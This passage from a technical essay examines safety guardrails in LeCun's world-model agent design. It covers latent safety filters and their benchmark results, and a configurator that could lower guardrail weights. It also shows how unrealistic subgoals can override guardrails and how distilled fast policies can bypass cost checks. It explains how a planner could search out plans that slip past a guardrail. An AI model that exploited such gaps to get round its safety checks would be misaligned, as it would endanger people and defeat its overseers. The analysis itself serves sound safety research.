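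That filter switches abruptly between the task and the fallback. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) smoothed the corrections in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. The output of a classifier trained only to separate safe from failed images tends to jump between extremes, so V hardly changes until danger is close. They penalized such jumps and trained V on the task policy's actions as well as the fallback's, because a network trained only on cautious actions is inaccurate on ordinary ones. When they left the task policy's actions out of the training data, the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials in a simpler lifting test.

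*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses dangers missing from the training data. In one example, a world model trained without examples of a car entering a forbidden zone predicted that the car would jump out of the zone to safety. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. The fallback therefore steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known accidents.

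| Filter | Task | Runs | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy | Lift a block from between two others (simulated) | 50 | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy | Lift an open bag (real arm) | 15 | 73.4% | 26.4% | Not reported |
| Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, abrupt switching | Lift an open bag (real arm) | 60 | 62% | 0% | 62% |
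| Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, barrier function | Lift an open bag (real arm) | 60 | 62% | 0% | 20% |
| Seo and colleagues, filter without uncertainty | Pull a block from a stack (simulated) | 1,000 | 41% | 30% | 1% |
| Seo and colleagues, UNISafe | Pull a block from a stack (simulated) | 1,000 | 41% | 20% | 8% |

The filters reduced failures in every row. The zeros are encouraging, but a robot with no spills in 60 runs could still have a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The last column matters too, because freezing is safe in these tasks but might not be in others, such as driving on a motorway.

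### When the world model is confidently wrong

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained their filter only on red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as bags, but the world model predicted that they would move like the Skittles bags, so the filter relied on wrong predictions.

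UNISafe is meant to catch such cases, but its networks can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. The car also crashed when using a filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). That filter adjusts its threshold when V differs from its training target, but both come from the same inaccurate world model.

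Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the sensors show a moment later. If recent predictions missed by a distance q in latent space, the filter uses the lowest V among all states within q of the next prediction. On the slippery patch, q grew quickly, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a Franka arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded throws in 480 runs. When the world model received outdated camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival. UNISafe had the fewest failures in a simulated task with a deliberately mismatched world model, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes cautious only after it observes errors, so it could still fail to prevent an accident caused by the first bad prediction.

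### Giving the guardrail its own encoder

Like any cost over latent representations, a safety filter can't use information that the encoder leaves out. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the effect of such an omission in a JEPA world model from a paper LeCun co-wrote. The planner steers a ball through a simulated maze in which a block appears at a random place. The block is visible in the images, but the encoder almost completely omits it from the representation. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter on this representation classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

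A safety filter that gives one verdict per group of similar-looking situations can avoid collisions only by refusing safe actions too. If a group contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, the filter must either refuse or allow all ten. Mootz and colleagues prove that, to miss no recorded hazard, such a filter must refuse at least the safe actions in these mixed groups. Those were 96–97% of safe actions with the planner's representation and 44–46% with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. A trained classifier can be more precise because it can give different verdicts within a group.

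They then ran the unchanged planner with a filter on each representation. The table reports goals reached as a share of the episodes in which the ball could reach its goal, and collisions as a share of all episodes.

| What the filter uses | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| The planner's representation | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
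| A separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| The true state | 74% | 3% | 0% |

Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, while the separate encoder prevented most collisions without hurting task performance. This result comes from one simulated maze, but it suggests giving the guardrails in LeCun's design their own encoder instead of having them score the same representation that the planner uses. If that encoder were frozen, drift in the world model's latent coordinates would also not affect the guardrails, so the world model could keep learning.

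### Which guarantees survive learning

Training does not change the override rule itself, which is ordinary code. This supports LeCun's contrast with fine-tuning, since one filter can protect a robot from several controllers that the filter was not trained with.

The proof that the robot stays safe holds only with extra margins. Mootz and colleagues summarize two results about these margins. Paul Lutkus and others showed that a barrier function in latent space protects the real system if it enforces a distance from danger proportional to the world model's largest error. Earlier work by Mootz and others adds a margin for states that the encoder merges. If the encoder merges a state 0.5 metres from a ledge with one 0.1 metres from it, a certificate for the first applies to the second only after 0.4 metres is subtracted. Engineers need the true state to calculate either margin, but a robot that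 works from camera images doesn't have it.

Most other guarantees become statistical, and researchers usually obtain them by conformal calibration, which sets a threshold using held-out examples. Mootz and colleagues used a classifier to give a danger score to one hazardous action from each of 598 episodes, then refused any action that scored at least as high as the eleventh lowest of these. A new hazard from the same source has at most a 2% chance of getting through. This bound holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier refuses more safe actions. Kim and colleagues calibrated a filter to let through 12% of spills by a robot pouring from an opaque bottle. With a full bottle, the robot spilled in 14% of 50 runs, both with a camera alone and with an added touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the filter let it pour in 60% of runs with the touch sensor and 18% without it.

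These guarantees can be narrower than they sound. UNISafe's calibration limits how often the filter raises false alarms by mistaking familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't limit how many dangers the filter misses. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance. With the settings for their simulated arm and a run of 100 steps, it ensures with 95% probability that the error stays within the allowance on at least 53% of steps. They state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

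A safety filter with a low average miss rate can also miss many more hazards of one type. In the maze, the filter on the planner's representation let through 1.8% of all hazards, consistent with its calibration, but 15.3% of those caused by the block.

Calibration assumes that new hazards resemble those in the calibration data, which is the most serious gap for LeCun's design. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave actions proposed by a planner to future work. In their tests, the planner at least ignored the filter when choosing a plan, whereas LeCun's planner would search for plans the guardrail accepts. If a guardrail misses 2% of hazards and its errors are independent, a planner that tries 100 hazardous plans has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The planner will choose that plan if it also has the lowest task cost.

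## The configurator and the fast policy: learned parts that reweight or skip the fixed costs

A guardrail that measures danger correctly still has no effect if another part of the agent lowers its weight or chooses an action without computing it. LeCun's architecture allows both, because the configurator sets the weights of the cost terms and the fast policy picks actions without using the cost. Neither changes the formula of the intrinsic cost, so both are compatible with LeCun's rule that training must not change it.

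### Reweighting a fixed cost

LeCun's cost module multiplies each fixed term of the intrinsic cost by a weight u and each term of the critic by a weight v, then adds the results. The configurator can change every u and v from one task to the next. This is useful when, for example, a robot is carrying someone out of a burning house and its hunger term should count for less than usual.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine. A guardrail cost, IC₁, rises as the robot passes closer to people, and a critic term, TC₁, predicts how many minutes the delivery will take. A crowded corridor takes 4 minutes and has a total guardrail cost of 3, while a detour takes 9 minutes and has a guardrail cost of 0.

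| Guardrail weight u₁ | Delivery weight v₁ | Total for the corridor | Total for the detour | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 9 | Detour |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 9 | Corridor |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 18 | Corridor |

With a delivery weight of 1, the robot switches to the corridor once the guardrail weight falls below 5/3. It also switches if the guardrail weight stays at 2 and the delivery weight doubles, because the choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

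LeCun saw part of this danger. He warns that people might lose control over the agent's drives and guardrails if the configurator could alter the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, so he suggests that it adjust only the weights of a simple sum. He would allow much more flexible changes to the critic. But in the hospital example, changing a single weight, which can be the critic's, is enough to reverse the plan.

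### What would train the configurator

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun's paper doesn't specify how the configurator would learn to adjust the guardrails. LeCun's paper also doesn't specify how the configurator would learn to choose subgoals. What the configurator learns depends heavily on the score used to train it.

If training rewarded a low weighted cost, the configurator could get a perfect score by setting every weight to zero. If training rewarded fast deliveries, it would favour a guardrail weight of 1, with which the robot arrives in 4 minutes, over a weight of 2, with which it takes 9. A safer score would use fixed reference weights, such as 2 for the guardrail and 1 for the delivery, whatever weights the configurator chose for planning. The corridor would then score 10 and the detour 9, so training would discourage the configurator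 from lowering the guardrail weight.

Even with that score, the configurator could misgeneralize. If the corridors were always empty at night during training, setting a low guardrail weight at night would never have worsened the score, so training would not have corrected it. The robot could then drive too close to visitors on the first night the corridors are busy.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) later proposes a controller with a hardwired core. This controller, System M, connects and disconnects the agent's other parts and can give them targets and internal rewards. Its core would be a fixed table that determines when the agent explores, plans or acts.

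"Hardwired" here means that System M is fixed for the lifetime of one agent, so it cannot drift while the agent works. An outer search modelled on evolution would tune it over millions of simulated lifetimes, using a fitness function that people write. That function can be misspecified, and the search may settle on a table that works well only in the simulated environments. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge a tension between adaptability and control, and say that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it. They offer System M as a blueprint and have not built it.

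### Which settings to keep out of reach

The simplest protection is a fixed lower bound on each guardrail weight, which takes only one comparison per weight to enforce. *Safety Implications* notes that people can change the agent's motives only through the configurator, and a lower bound would still let them make a guardrail stricter.

Because only the ratio matters, designers must also cap the other weights. They must limit the critic's output too, since doubling its forecasts has the same effect as doubling its weight. Suppose the largest delivery weight is 2 and the forecasts of two plans can differ by at most 50 minutes. Breaking the guardrail can then save at most 100, so a guardrail cost above 100 rules out any violation that no other term favours. Designers could avoid this calculation by making the guardrail a constraint instead of a cost.

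The configurator can also affect a guardrail without changing any weight. In LeCun's design, it primes the perception module to extract whatever is relevant to the current task. If a person in an alcove is irrelevant to delivering medicine, the encoder may leave her out of the representation, and the guardrail cost will then be zero whatever its weight. Giving the guardrails their own encoder, which improved safety in Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment, would prevent this only if the configurator could not adjust that encoder.

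### Subgoals as temporary costs

Hierarchical planning creates the same problem each time a higher level sets a subgoal. In LeCun's scheme, the higher level's "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet. A cost module measures how far a lower-level state is from meeting the condition, and the lower level searches for actions that reduce this subgoal cost.

Suppose the top level of a self-driving car's planner sets a subgoal of reaching the station in 10 minutes, but the drive takes 15 minutes at a legal speed. Speeding would get the car there on time but incur a guardrail cost of 10. If each minute of delay costs 1, the legal drive costs 5 and the car obeys the limit. If each minute of delay costs 3, the legal drive costs 15 and the car speeds. The top level has then overridden the guardrail by giving an unrealistic subgoal a high weight.

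The top level may be unable to foresee this conflict. LeCun wants high-level representations to omit details that are hard to predict far ahead, such as other cars and traffic lights, so a guardrail that depends on those details can work only at a lower level. As a partial remedy, he suggests optimizing all the levels jointly instead of planning from the top down. The planner would then weigh the cost of speeding against the deadline and might choose a later train. This takes more computation, because the lower level has to replan whenever the higher level changes its subgoals.

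### Turning plans into habits

Planning is slow, and LeCun's agent has a single world model that can serve only one task at a time. For everything else it relies on the fast policies of Mode-1, several of which can run at once. If a robot is walking while it plans where to put a tray, a Mode-1 policy would have to control its steps.

The agent learns a fast policy by distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the results of a slower procedure. It first plans in Mode-2 and obtains the actions ǎ[0] to ǎ[T]. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce

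D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where D measures the difference between the planned action, ǎ[t], and the policy's action, A(s[t]). The policy can afterwards act alone or give the planner a good first proposal. In Mode-1 the cost module still computes the cost of the current state, but this doesn't affect the choice of action. LeCun's claim that his systems can do nothing but fulfil their goals therefore applies at most to Mode-2. The fast policy also gives up an advantage that *Safety Implications* sees in the architecture, the chance to inspect a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent carries it out.

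A policy can copy safe plans closely and still be unsafe, because D compares only actions, not their consequences. Suppose a person is standing in a robot's path, and the planner passes 1 metre to the left half the time and 1 metre to the right the other half. A policy that always goes left is safe, but its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A policy that goes straight ahead has a squared error of 1 every time, so training favours it, and the robot hits the person. A policy that outputs a probability for each action can avoid this mistake.

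Small errors can also add up. Each one takes the robot slightly away from the states in the planner's examples, and the policy is less accurate outside those states, so the next error tends to be larger. Engineers call this covariate shift. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which engineers run the learned policy, use the planner to compute what it would have done in the states the policy reached, and add these examples to the training data.

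Distilled behaviour can also outlast the costs that produced it. If engineers make a guardrail stricter, the planner applies the new version at the next step, but the fast policy keeps reproducing the old plans until someone retrains it. Likewise, if the configurator lowers a guardrail weight during an emergency and the agent distils the resulting plans, the policy may keep acting as if the weight were still low long after the emergency ends.

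### How often copied policies break constraints

*SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) tested distillation on a point that must move around a circular obstacle to a target. The teacher, a trained network rather than a planner, avoided the obstacle in all 500 test scenarios. A simpler policy that copied its actions entered the obstacle in 60.8% of them. Another policy, built from the same twelve mathematical terms but trained directly on the cost of its own simulated paths, entered it in only 0.2%, so the simpler form did not cause the failures.

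The copy's actions differed from the teacher's by at most 0.08 in the states the teacher visited, but by up to 0.35 in the states the copy reached. The teacher also came within about 0.02 of the edge of the obstacle, which had a radius of 1.5. A proof that the copy was safe would have required the teacher to stay at least about 0.32 away. Measured as squared distance from the centre minus squared radius, these margins are 0.06 and 1.05. Planners that minimize cost often pass close to a constraint, since a wider margin usually takes more time or effort. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) similarly found that small deviations from the expert could cause violations at critical moments, such as a tight turn at high speed.

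In *VIGOR-MPC*, Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026) copied a planner that drove a simulated race car around obstacles. One network learned to output the steering and motor commands directly, and its car crashed on 89 of 100 obstacle layouts. A smaller network learned to set only the cost parameters of a planner that looked six steps ahead. With this network, the car completed 99 of the same layouts and stopped safely on the other.

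The smaller network works much like a configurator, except that it does not set the track and obstacle boundaries, which enter the planner separately. The result suggests that a learned module can safely adjust a planner's task costs if it cannot change the constraints. The result also depends on detecting the obstacles, which had a distinctive colour.

| Task | Controller | Time per decision | Runs that broke a constraint |
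|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around an obstacle | Numerical optimizer | 1.84 ms | 0% |
| Moving around an obstacle | Teacher network | 0.028 ms | 0% |
| Moving around an obstacle | Copy of the teacher's actions | 0.017 ms | 60.8% |
| Moving around an obstacle | Same terms, trained on the cost | 0.017 ms | 0.2% |
| Racing | Planner looking 25 steps ahead, from images | 545 ms | Not reported |
| Racing | Planner looking 6 steps ahead, learned cost parameters | 31.6 ms | 0% |
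| Racing | Copy of the teacher's actions | Not reported | 89% |

Imitation can work much better when the only measure is average reward. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied TD-MPC2, which trains its fast policy to choose actions that its critic values highly. On a simple simulated walking robot, the policy alone did about as well as the full planner, but it did much worse on a running humanoid and a running dog. When Wang, Guo and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the planner instead, it nearly matched the planner's reward. Keeping the planner's examples up to date added 10–20% to the training time. These tests had no guardrails, and a policy could match a planner's average reward but still fail in rare, dangerous situations.

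Methods that choose which plans to copy can introduce their own bias. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) gave more weight to actions from episodes with high rewards. Together with two changes to how the agent trains and uses its critic, this raised the average return on a difficult balancing task from 98 to 387, though results on other tasks were mixed. In an agent with guardrails, the same weighting could favour risks that happened to turn out well. A robot that rushes past a child without touching her finishes sooner and incurs no collision cost, so its policy would copy that episode more strongly than a careful one.

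### Keeping the fast policy within the guardrails

One remedy is to include the constraint in the policy's training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternated ordinary imitation steps with steps that moved the policy's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In a simulated race, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% to 1% without slower laps. The method adds computation during training but not when the policy acts. It requires a known set of safe actions for each state, and it gives no guarantee in states that training did not cover.

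Another remedy is to check the policy while the agent is working. LeCun's paper already describes rolling a fast policy forward in imagination to give the planner a starting point. The world model predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to, the policy picks its next action from that state, and the two alternate. The agent could apply the guardrail terms to these predicted states and start planning, or brake, if any term is too high. This takes much less computation than planning. A planner that tries 300 action sequences of ten steps in each of five rounds makes 15,000 predictions, whereas a check ten steps ahead makes 10. Like the safety filters that override a robot's actions, the check is only as good as the encoder and world model it relies on. It would also briefly occupy the agent's only world model.

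Designers could also reserve planning for risky situations. If 5% of decisions needed the long-horizon race planner, which takes 545 milliseconds per decision, planning would average about 27 milliseconds across all decisions. The real car that Trisovic and colleagues tested made 30 decisions a second, which allows 33 milliseconds for each, so the average would fit. But every planned decision would still arrive about 16 steps late, and risky situations often leave the least time. The short-horizon planner takes 31.6 milliseconds, so it would just fit within one step.

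The system also needs a way to recognize risky situations. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M could respond to signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. However, a policy can be confident when it is wrong, and the CoinRun agent that could ask a mentor for help mostly asked after it had already missed the coin. For physical dangers, a crude fixed trigger would be more dependable, such as a laser scanner that switches the robot to planning whenever anything comes within 2 metres. The robot would then plan more often than necessary, and in a busy hospital corridor it might hardly use its fast policy at all.
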